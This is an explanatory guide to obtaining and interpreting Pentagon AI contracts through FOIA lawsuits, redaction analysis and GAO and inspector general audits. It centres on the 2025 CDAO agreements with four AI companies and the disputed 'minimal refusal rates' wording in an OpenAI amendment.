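Sometimes an agency refuses to say whether it has any records, because the answer would reveal exempt information. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA used to try to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. An intelligence agency could answer this way if someone asked whether it uses a particular model for a particular operation.

The main way to defeat a Glomar response, in which an agency refuses to confirm or deny that records exist, is to show that the government has already officially acknowledged the fact. The Pentagon named eight companies when it announced its agreements for classified networks, so it could hardly refuse to confirm that those agreements exist. It could more plausibly refuse for a company it has not named. A requester shouldn't treat a Glomar response as a hint that a contract exists, since agencies are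 supposed to answer the same way when there is none.

### The Intercept's lawsuit

The Intercept's case shows that a narrow request can produce substantial but incomplete results. The outlet worked with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the request asked the Pentagon for only final, executed contract documents, excluding drafts.

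The outlet reported on the records in two articles on 8 September 2026. By then it had more than 400 pages covering all four companies, and The Intercept links to a collection of them on the nonprofit's website. Neither article gives the date of the request, the court or the case number, so readers who want to follow the schedule need to find the docket.

The records include an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026, so the Pentagon must have searched for it on or after that day, at most 193 days before publication. That is fairly quick for a military FOIA case, and the request's narrow scope probably helped.

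When the articles appeared, the Pentagon had released a document covering OpenAI's work on classified networks, but The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents for the other companies. The government also said it had released the wrong version of one OpenAI document. Its lawyer promised the correct version but did not give "a definitive timeline".

A requester who had not sued could only write back to the Pentagon and hope for an answer. Because The Intercept sued, it can ask the judge to set a date and ask for a sworn explanation of how the search for executed agreements produced a draft, if that is what happened. This makes the lawsuit valuable even though the Pentagon had already released hundreds of pages.

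### Other suits over government AI

Several other groups have sued over AI records, mostly because agencies didn't answer in time. The table shows how each group described the status of its requests when it sued or announced its suit. These are the plaintiffs' accounts, but the dates of requests and replies are easy to check, and a plaintiff has little reason to get them wrong.

| Plaintiff | Requested | Sued | Records sought | Response by then |
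| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American Oversight | 18 June 2025 | 21 April 2026 | Contracts, emails and data-access rules involving Palantir | 619 redacted pages from the IRS; no records from the other four agencies |
| Democracy Forward | June and July 2025 | 1 October 2025 | Use of AI in writing and cutting regulations | Acknowledgements, but no records |
| Protect Democracy | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Rules and terms for government review of AI models | No records |
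| The War Horse | 31 July 2026 | 15 September 2026 | Senior Pentagon officials' use of generative AI | No records |

American Oversight's suit is the closest to a contract case. The group asked for the agreements and also for the rules on Palantir's access to personal data. The rules could matter more than the contracts. American Oversight (2026) says it wants to know what safeguards exist, if any, and the contracts alone might not show them, because an agency can set the limits on access in a memo or even an email.

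Democracy Defenders Fund says The War Horse, a newsroom, is seeking records created by the defense secretary, other senior officials and the head of the CDAO. The newsroom hopes to find out whether these officials enter classified or sensitive information into commercial AI tools. A log of their prompts would be better evidence of this than any contract clause, but it would be harder to get. The Pentagon could claim that the prompts contain classified information or internal deliberation, and it may not have kept them all.

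Democracy Forward's suit is against four civilian agencies, according to *AI Accountability and Governance in Focus*, a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. One of its subjects is SweetREX, a tool that staff linked to the Department of Government Efficiency developed at the housing department to review regulations. If government staff built the tool, there may be no contract for it, and a search by vendor would find nothing. A request that names the tool could still produce emails, instructions and test results. Democracy Forward's *FOIA Lawsuit* explains that the group has also sued the housing and state departments over the use of AI to carry out major policies.

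### Backlogs and realistic waiting times

The 20-day deadline is a poor guide to how long a request will take. The Justice Department counted about 267,000 overdue requests across the government at the end of fiscal year 2024, up from about 201,000 a year earlier. Arkin told the Senate in March 2026 that agencies still had trouble meeting the deadlines. GAO had advised DHS to have its branches write plans for reducing their backlogs, and DHS had agreed and was working on it.

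Individual cases are a better guide to a request for one contract than a government-wide total, because many requests are for people's own immigration files or other personal records. The IRS took 253 days to send American Oversight its first pages. ICE had sent nothing after 307 days, when the group sued. MuckRock's *OUSD(I&S) 5.19.23* (2023) records a request, unrelated to AI, for a Pentagon contract identified by its award number. The Pentagon answered after 113 days. It had found 125 pages and released only some of them.

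Someone requesting a contract should probably plan to wait four months to a year for the first pages, although three cases are too few to establish an average and people are more likely to publicise a long wait. Anyone who needs the text for a hearing or a vote should ask for expedited processing at the start and be ready to sue.

### Which terms a requester is likely to get

The table gives rough expectations for an unclassified AI agreement or an unclassified part of a larger one. These expectations are based on the exemptions and, for deliverables and oversight, on what The Intercept received.

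| Part of the agreement | Likely result | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parties, dates and signature page | Released, perhaps without some names | Personal privacy (Exemption 6) |
| Standard clauses | Released | Little legal ground for withholding |
| Total value and obligations | Released | Often public already |
| General purpose and tasks | Mostly released | Exemption 1, if the text names a mission |
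| Deliverables | Mixed | Exemptions 1 and 4 |
| Negotiated data rights | Mixed | Exemption 4 |
| Prices per user or unit | Often withheld | Exemption 4 |
| Limits on use | Uncertain | Exemptions 1 and 4 |
| Testing and oversight | Often withheld | Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 |
| The company's proposal | Withheld for five years if it led to an OTA | Exemption 3 |

The limits on use are the part most worth pursuing. They govern what the government may do, and a general prohibition reveals little about how a model works or what it costs. If an agency withholds them under Exemption 4 alone, a requester has good arguments on appeal, especially where the company has already described the limits in public. If the agency also cites Exemption 1, those arguments may not get the passage released, because the agency needs only one valid exemption to withhold it.

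## Establishing what a released contract shows

A released contract may still leave it unclear what the parties agreed to. The agency may have blacked out the most important passages, and readers may not be able to tell whether the released text is the version the parties signed. Both problems affect the papers The Intercept obtained through its FOIA lawsuit on the Pentagon's four 2025 AI agreements. The outlet links to the files, so readers can check its account against them.

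### What the four 2025 agreements contain

CDAO's agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic cover much more than developing "agentic AI workflows", which is how CDAO described the work when it announced the awards. All four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and all four agreements have a section on sharing information in both directions.

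Under that section, the companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models and comment on its plans for adopting AI. They also brief officials on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. The Pentagon can give the companies test data for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its AI plans.

The companies also agreed to run risk forecasting exercises, in which they predict the dangers of their next models so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise". Their engineers and policy experts take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. The Pentagon hoped this exchange would help refine the models for areas "such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

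The Intercept found much of this wording in all four agreements, so the Pentagon probably worked from a template. That would make any differences between the agreements more informative. Google's, for example, provides for briefings on how adversaries use AI and for several staff seminars on "responsible AI". The seminars don't restrict what the Pentagon may do with Google's models.

#### Duties, permissions and hopes

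A contract may require some things and only allow others. The companies must provide briefings, but the information they receive from the Pentagon "could include" briefings on missions, so the agreements don't show that any company has learned about a particular operation. Even a requirement is evidence only of what a company promised. To find out whether Google held its seminars, an outsider would need a delivery record, an invoice or an account from someone who attended.

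A general phrase is also easy to overinterpret. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI and military conflict, told The Intercept that company engineers were helping to build systems "for surveillance, targeting, and killing". She also argued that the companies' public red lines are hard to reconcile with contracts to build "autonomous systems". She may be right about where the work leads, but that phrase doesn't establish that any of the companies agreed to build autonomous weapons. It could mean an armed drone, an unarmed supply vehicle or a software agent that processes paperwork.

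The risk forecasting clause has a similar problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, sees a conflict of interest in letting companies report the risks of their own products. The conflict is real because a vendor has reasons to play down some dangers and exaggerate others. But the companies know things about their unreleased models that nobody else does, and the clause doesn't stop the Pentagon from getting independent advice. Outsiders would need other records to learn whether it does.

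The Intercept's articles don't quote any limits on use from the 2025 agreements. Any limits could be in a policy that the agreements cite or under a redaction, or there may have been none at that stage. Readers can narrow this down by checking the original agreements for references to other documents.

### What a redaction can show

A redacted page still contains some information. The table shows what a reader can reasonably infer from it.

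| What the reader sees | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A complete clause | Someone wrote these words into this version | Whether the parties signed this version, and whether a later one replaced it |
| A heading above blacked-out text | This version deals with that subject | Who has a duty, and how strict it is |
| A blacked-out block with no heading | There is text here, of roughly this length | What the text is about |
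| An exemption code | The agency's legal reason for withholding the text | Whether the reason is valid |
| No mention of a subject | The visible text doesn't cover it | Whether a redacted passage or another document does |

Exemption codes usually appear beside or on top of the blacked-out text. The code "(b)(4)", for example, means Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information. A passage with only that code is more likely to contain a price or a technical method than a military mission. If an agency puts several codes on a whole page, readers can learn much less from them, because each may apply to a different sentence.

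The exemption code on a redaction is only the agency's claim that it can withhold the text, and a judge may find the agency's explanation inadequate. Mealey's reported that this happened in a 2024 case over Pentagon AI records.

Readers can infer from the blacked-out deliverables in later versions of the four agreements that the projects grew, but not that the new work involved weapons. The military secrecy that the Pentagon cited could also cover the name of a network, and corporate confidentiality could cover an unreleased product.

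### How OpenAI's agreement changed in February 2026

OpenAI's papers include two contract amendments from February. The Pentagon numbered one P00003. The other, dated 27 February, allowed the use of OpenAI's models on classified networks and is presumably P00004, the next number in the sequence. The table compares the two texts as The Intercept describes them.

| Item | P00003 | February 27 amendment |
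| --- | --- | --- |
| Main purpose | Expands the 2025 prototype work | Extends the work to classified networks |
| Task on "OpenAI Mission Models" | Heading and some text visible | Same heading, with all the text redacted |
| Embedded OpenAI engineers | Not reported | Clause visible |
| "System Oversight" | Not reported | Heading visible, with all the text redacted |
| Evidence of signature | A separate form that both sides signed on 6 February | OpenAI signed on 27 February |

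#### The mission models

Both texts have a task headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". According to the released P00003, these are models "designed for national security use cases" that have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the signed version contained the phrase about refusal rates.

They don't seem to deny that OpenAI agreed to work on mission models, and the February 27 amendment still has the heading. OpenAI had already offered governments "custom models for national security" on a limited basis in its June 2025 announcement of the Pentagon award. The dispute is therefore much more about how the contract described the models than about whether OpenAI would supply them.

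The Pentagon may have redacted the task in the February 27 amendment to hide the same phrase, but there are more ordinary explanations. Different staff may have reviewed the two documents, or the later text may contain classified details because it concerns classified networks. The amendment may also describe the models in different words.

A requester can still use the inconsistency. If the two passages are the same, the Pentagon has already released the text and will have trouble justifying withholding it now. If they differ, the requester can ask the Pentagon to release at least the sentences that both versions share.

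#### The embedded engineers

Under the February 27 amendment, OpenAI will place engineers within the military to help government staff set up and use its system. The engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. The list of settings is open-ended because the clause uses the phrase "including, but not limited to".

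The word "can" again expresses permission. The clause shows that the parties planned for OpenAI staff to work close to military operations, but not how many engineers went or where.

The released clause also partly supports a public claim. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* promised security-cleared engineers "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". The clause supports the part about engineers, but as The Intercept describes it, it is about helping the military use the system, which is different from checking how the military uses it. The promise about safety researchers might be in a redacted section, or OpenAI might have made it only in public.

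#### The oversight section

The heading "System Oversight" could mean that OpenAI monitors the military's use of its models, that military staff must review the models' outputs, or even that administrators watch the network for security problems. These arrangements would protect against very different things, and only the first would let OpenAI see what the Pentagon does with its technology.

The heading is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI can enforce its limits. But it gives requesters something specific to appeal. They can ask the Pentagon to release at least the sentences that state who oversees whom, since those needn't reveal how the monitoring works.

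#### Later changes

The February 27 amendment may not be the current text. On March 3, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed to add more protections against domestic surveillance after a public backlash, but hadn't formally signed the new language. If they later signed it as a change to this agreement, there should be another modification with a higher number.

HigherGov dates the award record's last edit to March 31, which would fit a modification signed that month but doesn't prove there was one. Anyone who quotes the February 27 amendment should give its date and not call it "OpenAI's contract" as if nothing had changed since.

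### Why Google and xAI might still have oversight terms

The Intercept reports that none of the released papers on Google and xAI has a section like "System Oversight". This doesn't show that OpenAI negotiated oversight and its competitors didn't, mainly because the Pentagon hadn't released the documents needed for a fair comparison.

OpenAI's oversight section is in its amendment for classified networks. When The Intercept published its articles, it had documents from Google's and xAI's prototype agreements and other amendments, but it was still waiting for their equivalents of the classified-network amendment. The Intercept lists the oversight section among the additions of 27 February, so OpenAI's earlier documents apparently lacked it too. A reader relying on those earlier documents in January 2026 would have concluded that OpenAI had no oversight terms, a month before it signed some.

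Even a complete set of documents might not use OpenAI's section title. Google's terms could be under "Monitoring" or "Human Review", or in a security plan attached to the agreement. The Pentagon could also have redacted the heading along with the text. Requesting "all terms on oversight, monitoring or human review" is better than requesting a section by OpenAI's title.

If the Pentagon released Google's full amendment for classified networks, with every heading visible and every attachment included, and none of it mentioned oversight, that would be good evidence that Google's written agreement had no oversight terms. Google could still have an informal oversight arrangement with the Pentagon, but it would be hard to enforce.

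### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

A model's refusal rate is the share of requests it declines. The rate depends heavily on which requests are used, since a model that never refuses to summarise a report may always refuse to help design a nerve agent.

The released P00003 doesn't define "minimal", and according to The Intercept it doesn't describe which kinds of request the model should accept. Khlaaf told the outlet that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". A milder reading is that the Pentagon wanted a model that wouldn't refuse ordinary military work. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, a request that a military planner might consider routine. Both readings fit the wording, and a reader would need the test requests and a target rate to choose between them.

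A model with a low refusal rate may also be subject to strict contractual limits. It might answer every question about surveillance even though the contract forbids the Pentagon from asking some of them. The safeguard would then depend entirely on the Pentagon following the contract.

#### How the story changed

The Intercept's request excluded drafts, and none of the documents it received carried a draft label. It also received a form that both sides signed on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. But the form and the text with the disputed phrase are separate files.

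The Intercept asked the government whether the text was part of the final agreement. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested the text might be a draft, but said he wasn't sure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full explanation and later stopped replying. Days after the first confirmation, the Justice Department lawyer said the text "was not the final version" and that the Pentagon would send the correct one.

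#### If the text was a draft

OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon removed it before they signed. This account explains the denials and the lawyer's correction, and it fits the signed form. Officials often give a draft the number it will have when signed, so several versions of P00003 could exist, and the form could refer to a later one. The Pentagon may have kept the draft and the form in the same folder.

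This account doesn't explain why the Pentagon sent a draft in response to a request that excluded drafts, or why its lawyer then confirmed the wrong text. An ordinary filing mistake could explain both. The lawyer probably relied on the Pentagon staff who had found the document, and so may have repeated their mistake. The confirmation is therefore weaker evidence for the released text than it seems.

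The number of disputed documents is also unclear. The Intercept's longer article on the four agreements mentions two documents that show the request for fewer refusals, and reports that the Pentagon and OpenAI called both drafts. Its article on the dispute discusses only the P00003 text. If the second document is a separate copy of the contract text, the Pentagon made the same mistake twice, which is a little harder to attribute to chance.

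#### If the parties signed it

If the phrase was in the signed P00003, the release, the missing draft label and the lawyer's first answer are easy to explain. But OpenAI issued a specific denial, saying it "has never agreed to contract language requiring" minimal refusal rates. The government's lawyer also promised a corrected document in a lawsuit where a judge could order the Pentagon to produce it. If that document contained the phrase, either statement could become very embarrassing.

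The Pentagon's statement is narrower than OpenAI's. Its spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That would be true even if the parties had signed a contract containing the phrase on 6 February and removed it three weeks later. In that case, however, OpenAI's claim that it never agreed to the phrase would be false, as would the lawyer's statement that the released text wasn't final. Bliss may have used the word "active" without intending this distinction.

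Both OpenAI and the Pentagon have an interest in denying the story, and they may have consulted each other, so the second denial adds less evidence than the first. The Intercept has disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. The lawsuit could affect how The Intercept presents the story, but the documents came from the government.

#### A rough calculation

Probabilities can help show which part of the disagreement matters most. The inputs below are illustrative assumptions and are not based on data about past FOIA releases.

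| Evidence | Assumption | Chance that the signed P00003 had the phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Pentagon released an unmarked text after a request that excluded drafts | 80 percent of such texts are the signed version | 80 percent |
| Its lawyer confirmed the text | 90 percent likely if it was the signed version, 60 percent if it was a draft | 86 percent |
| The lawyer reversed the confirmation, and both parties denied signing the phrase | 5 percent likely if it was the signed version, 90 percent if it was a draft | 25 percent |

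The calculation starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the text was the signed version. The lawyer's confirmation multiplies the odds by 90/60, which makes them 6 to 1. The reversal and the denials together multiply them by 5/90, which leaves odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 25 percent. The signed form isn't in the table because the parties signed some version of P00003 under both accounts, so the form barely favours either.

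The estimate depends almost entirely on the 5 percent chance that the parties would deny a phrase they had really signed. Raising that chance to 20 percent makes it 57 percent likely that they signed the phrase, while lowering it to 1 percent makes it about 6 percent likely. Most disagreement about this story is probably about how far to trust the denials, and closer study of the released pages won't resolve it.

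The released document seems more likely to be a draft than the signed contract, but the evidence doesn't settle the question. It is too weak to support writing that "OpenAI agreed to minimal refusal rates", or writing without attribution that "the Pentagon released a draft by mistake". OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the refusal-rate wording, so a writer can report with confidence that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, whichever version the parties signed.

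#### What would settle it

By early December 2026, there seemed to be no public report that the Pentagon had produced the corrected document. It may still have done so, since the government can send records to a requester without announcing it. The parties' status reports in the court docket are the best place to check.

A long delay would be slight evidence against the draft account, because the Pentagon should be able to find a contract it signed in February. But its staff may also need time to review the text for redactions again and consult OpenAI. If a three-month delay were one and a half times as likely when the parties had signed the phrase as when they had not, the 25 percent in the example would rise to 33 percent.

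The corrected document might not settle the matter either. If the Pentagon redacts the description of the mission models, as it did in the February 27 amendment, readers won't know whether it contains the phrase. The Intercept could then ask for a sworn statement from the officer who signed the agreement. If the office filed a copy in Electronic Data Access, the Pentagon's internal system for signed contracts, The Intercept could also request that copy, which should be harder to confuse with a draft.

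The negotiating emails from before 6 February would also be useful. If OpenAI rejected the phrase, a message or marked-up draft should show it. The Intercept's request excluded drafts, so someone would have to file another request. OpenAI could also publish the signed page, although it might need the Pentagon's consent.

### A checklist for reading a released contract

1. Find the signatures and their dates, and check that they belong to the text. If they are on a separate form, look for a title, version date or page count that identifies the text the parties were signing. A matching modification number isn't enough, because drafts can have the same number.

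2. Put the modifications in order and compare them with the public award record. Ask the agency about any missing number, and check for changes after the last one it released. When a clause appears in one version and disappears from the next, find out whether the parties deleted it, moved it or replaced the whole section.

3. List every attachment, policy and earlier agreement that the contract incorporates. Request the missing ones by name, with the version that applied on the day of signing. A company can revise a policy on its website, and the contract may be tied to the old version.

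4. Record the exemption code and approximate length of each redaction. Look for the same passage in other released documents, including those of other companies, and cite any visible copy in an appeal. If a block has no code, ask the agency for its legal reason.

5. Compare companies only through documents of the same kind and from the same stage of the work. Check the attachments as well as the headings before concluding that one company lacks a term. If a document is still missing, write "not in the released papers" and name the document.

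## Using audits, inspector general reports and congressional requests

Government auditors can usually read a contract that a FOIA requester would get only in redacted form. The most important auditors for AI contracts are GAO, which works for Congress, and inspectors general (IGs), who audit and investigate an agency from inside it. Both publish reports but rarely the contracts themselves, so outsiders get a second-hand account of what the contracts say.

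### What auditors can see

Federal law gives GAO a right to agencies' records, with exceptions mainly for intelligence activities, and GAO can sue an agency that refuses. The Inspector General Act gives inspectors general access to their own agencies' records and lets them subpoena documents from companies. The defense secretary may stop an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general that needs access to operational plans or intelligence, but the congressional committees must then be told.

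For the Pentagon cases in its April 2026 study of AI purchases, GAO worked with officials from two Pentagon offices to review the classified list of more than 200 AI activities. It chose four that had contracts or agreements, read those documents and interviewed the people who managed the projects.

Auditors still depend on existing records. If a company keeps the only records of how its model behaves, auditors need a subpoena or an audit clause like the one larger other transaction agreements (OTAs) normally include. A right of access to logs does not help if nobody logs what users ask the model to do.

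### How auditors choose their topics

GAO mostly studies what Congress asks it to. Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis requested the study of AI purchases. A second study, on the Pentagon's "responsible AI" programme, originated in a Senate committee report on the defense bill for fiscal year 2025. Such reports name the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, so searching them for "Comptroller General" and "artificial intelligence" can reveal a study a year or two before GAO publishes it. Outsiders can also suggest questions to committee staff.

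Inspectors general have more freedom, but they also take requests. The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) lists new projects on its website, often with the reason for each. In March 2026 it announced an audit of how the Pentagon prepares requirements for technology and consulting contracts, in support of a request from the department itself. Requests from senators can also work, but slowly. In May DoD OIG announced an evaluation of domestic troop deployments, 199 days after senators had asked for it.

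A project announcement shows only what the auditors intend to do. DefenseScoop (2024) reported on a planned evaluation of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) that would cover how the office buys AI. The inspector general's staff warned that the aims might change and gave no date for the results. The aims later changed, and the final report did not cover AI purchases.

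### Finding contract facts in an audit

An audit's opening summary is usually the worst place to look for contract terms. The table lists other places they appear.

| Where to look | What it can give | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope and methods | Which contracts the auditors read, and from when | GAO's 44 agreements date from September 2018 to February 2025 |
| List of cases | Names to search for in other records | Cyclops, an Army targeting system for a new combat vehicle |
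| Footnotes | Unfinished documents worth requesting | A Pentagon toolkit with standard AI contract clauses, still in development in September 2025 |
| Agency comments | Facts that officials dispute, and policies they plan to change | CDAO's plan to sign fewer data sharing agreements |
| Recommendation tracker | What the agency has done since | DHS's plan to start collecting lessons from AI purchases by July 2026 |

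Appendices can also correct the main text. In the body of the April report, GAO says FEMA had recently kept its damage-assessment vendor for another 12 months. In the appendix, GAO cites DHS officials as saying that FEMA had retired the system by February 2026. GAO also publishes an accessible version that includes the agencies' comment letters as searchable text, while the standard version may show them only as images.

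The wording of an audit shows how good its evidence is. Auditors write "we analyzed" or "we verified" when they checked something themselves, and "officials told us" when they didn't. For example, GAO reports that officials running Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding potential targets in imagery, "reported developing" more specific terms on data ownership. For USAi, a chatbot platform that GSA runs for other agencies, GAO states directly that the contract language limits vendors' access to users' chats. Readers can put more weight on the USAi statement, although GAO read contracts for both projects.

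When GAO marks a recommendation as implemented, this may show that officials wrote a document without showing whether anyone followed it. For example, on the recommendation tracker for a 2022 report on Pentagon AI strategy, GAO accepted that the department had met a recommendation because its 2023 strategy and guidance included the right principles.

An audit can also improve a FOIA request. FOIA doesn't cover GAO, but it does cover the agencies that gave GAO their files. A requester could ask the Pentagon for "all contracts and agreements provided to GAO for engagement 107859", the number of the April study. Someone has already collected those documents in one place, which should shorten the search, though the usual exemptions would still apply. Another audit may help explain why a response contains few records. In a 2024 report, DoD OIG recommended that the CDAO set up a records management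 programme and train all its staff in it. A requester who suspects that the CDAO missed records could cite this on appeal.

### What GAO found in 44 AI agreements

For the April study, GAO chose 13 purchases at four agencies: four at the Pentagon, four at DHS, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. It chose them to cover a variety of purchases, including different kinds of AI, contract types and stages of work. GAO calls the sample nongeneralizable, which means the findings show what happened in these purchases but can't be used to estimate how common a problem is across the government.

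#### Data rights

Like FEMA, which had trouble sharing its damage assessments, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven, was also unsure of its rights. Its officials held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff about who should own what, and afterwards they still wanted more training on the clauses. Some officials with older AI projects told GAO that the government should prioritize owning the data over buying the algorithm.

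The Maven officials found it hard to decide what rights they needed, even with legal help and a flagship programme. Their early contracts may well have contained less about data than an outsider would assume from the common reassurance in announcements that "the government owns its data".

#### Testing and performance

Maven's early contracts also lacked well-defined requirements because the Pentagon wanted the technology quickly. Officials said this kept them from holding vendors to their weekly deliverables, and that they were adding performance measures before awarding the next contracts. They also reported giving several vendors small contracts to test their products before making larger commitments.

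FEMA staff found that their damage-assessment model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but didn't record what they had said, so a FOIA request for test results could return no records even though staff had found a fault. At GSA, officials were running the leading models through a set of performance tests over time, partly to see whether new versions were worth their higher prices.

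#### Prices and types of agreement

GAO sometimes publishes figures that an agency would probably withhold from a requester as confidential business information. For example, Army officials told GAO that vendors had proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI in the XM-30 combat vehicle. The Army rejected the proposal, which would have cost more than $500 million a year in total. GAO doesn't name the vendor or the contract, so the figure indicates what companies ask for but can't be tied to an award.

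GAO also reports that the Air Force used a "partnership intermediary agreement" with the Wright Brothers Institute, a nonprofit, to help develop a chatbot, presumably the NIPRGPT system in the sample. These agreements pay a nonprofit to connect the government with companies and universities, so a search for contracts between the Air Force and AI companies would not find them.

#### What the study leaves out

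The newest of the 44 agreements dates from February 2025, four months before OpenAI's Pentagon award. GAO mentions the four frontier AI agreements in one sentence, which gives their $200 million ceilings but not the companies' names. It also doesn't discuss limits on what an agency may do with a vendor's model. It grouped the problems officials raised into six areas, which included pricing and access to experts but not usage restrictions. The 44 agreements may still have had such limits, because GAO was looking for difficulties in buying AI, and a limit that caused none would not have come up.

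GAO recommended that the four agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases, including good contract clauses, and send them to a shared repository. All four agreed. If they follow through, outsiders can request those files too. Readers can check progress on GAO's page for the report.

### What ten Pentagon officials said about responsible AI

GAO published its second study on 14 October 2026. "Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The deputy defense secretary set out its six tenets in a 2021 memo. They cover matters such as oversight, testing and real-time monitoring.

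From 12 June to 14 August 2025, GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components, such as military services and defense agencies, about one AI project each. Most of the results below come from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Question | Answers from the ten respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Do the project's requirements match the tenets? | Four said that none did |
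| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three didn't know |
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Has your component begun setting up an oversight body? | Nine had started or finished |

The four respondents whose requirements matched none of the tenets did not necessarily break a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the study, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not a department instruction, and that some of the projects were at an early stage (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Most teams had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets, so a project could be following some of them in practice without listing them in its requirements.

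The survey answers about risk are ambiguous. An office that has identified no risks may have a safe system, or it may not have looked for any. An answer of "don't know" about monitoring might mean that nobody had planned any, or that the person filling in the survey wasn't responsible for monitoring.

All of these results rest on what officials said about their own projects. As with the AI inventories, officials' admissions are better evidence than their assurances, so the three "don't know" answers about monitoring are stronger evidence than the seven promises to monitor.

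The sample is also very small. Even if GAO had drawn the ten projects at random from all those at the Pentagon, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. GAO instead took one project from each component, which makes the results even harder to generalise, and it warned against generalising from them.

#### The office behind the tenets

The study is more reliable on the CDAO itself, because staff numbers and meeting dates are easier to check than opinions about a project. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had permission to employ ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) led with that figure. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies while the Pentagon was restructuring it.

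The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials from four components told GAO they had run into problems during that period that the council could have helped with. The CDAO also signed its agreements with the four AI companies during that period, though the council was not necessarily supposed to review them.

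CDAO officials knew of 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the real total was higher, so the office in charge of AI policy didn't have a complete list. An official would need one to support a claim to Congress or a journalist that every Pentagon AI system has a certain safeguard. The difference between 378 and the "more than 200" on the classified list doesn't establish that the Pentagon's use of AI had nearly doubled, because the two lists may count different things.

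The meaning of "responsible AI" has also changed since the survey. According to GAO, the defense secretary's January 2026 strategy clarified that it means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A 2026 statement that a system complies with the Pentagon's responsible AI policy could therefore mean that the vendor's limits no longer apply.

### The Pentagon inspector general's work on AI

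The evaluation that DefenseScoop reported on is DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024) governance and acquisition process, published in November 2024. The title still mentions acquisition, but the IG's staff limited the evaluation to the CDAO's strategy and policy after finding how unfinished they were. They interviewed officials and read policy documents, and the report does not provide contract terms.

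The IG report is still useful as history. A directive defining the CDAO's responsibilities was due in June 2022 but was still a draft two years later. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organisations that the Pentagon had merged to create the CDAO, and the new drafts would have replaced or cancelled only six of them. The IG left one recommendation open pending publication of the directive and an accompanying instruction. GAO cites the directive in its October 2026 report, so the Pentagon has evidently issued at least that document since then.

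The IG promised only to "consider" a later evaluation of how the CDAO buys AI. DoD OIG announced its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) on 29 June, but this is probably not that evaluation. The announcement page gives a title and a project number but no objective. Recipients of the accompanying memorandum include the research and engineering chief (who now oversees the CDAO), the personnel chief, the chief information officer and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. That range of recipients suggests a check on recommendations from several past reports. If one of them is the recommendation left open in 2024, the IG will be checking policy documents rather than contracts.

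According to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the Pentagon renamed the CDAO on 18 November and moved its website to a new address. Researchers may need to search under the new name and should save copies of pages on the old site.

#### The Advana audit

The IG's most detailed recent work on the CDAO concerns Advana, a platform that collects data from 437 Pentagon systems and gives staff AI tools to analyse it. DoD OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) is a good example of auditors checking whether an office follows its own rules, though it isn't about any AI vendor's model.

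The auditors looked for a data sharing agreement for each of the 387 non-financial systems connected to Advana. To make sure the list of systems was complete, they read the query commands and watched officials generate it. They found no agreement for 78 systems. They also examined the access forms of 29 people with special privileges on the platform and found that 26 of the forms did not properly support that access. Twenty-three lacked a required signature, and 14 belonged to contractors whose recorded access had expired, in one case in May 2019.

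The auditors tested 20 security controls. Ten mainly require an organisation to have a policy and procedures, and the CDAO passed all ten. It failed five of the other ten, which cover tasks such as managing accounts and checking incoming data. Someone who had read only the CDAO's policies would have had a much better impression of Advana than the auditors did. Reading only the contract could likewise give someone too good an impression of an AI safeguard.

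The CDAO disputed parts of this, saying that the forms were four years old and that it had since automated the process. The auditors did not test whether the 14 contractors had received extensions, so some may have had good reason to keep their access.

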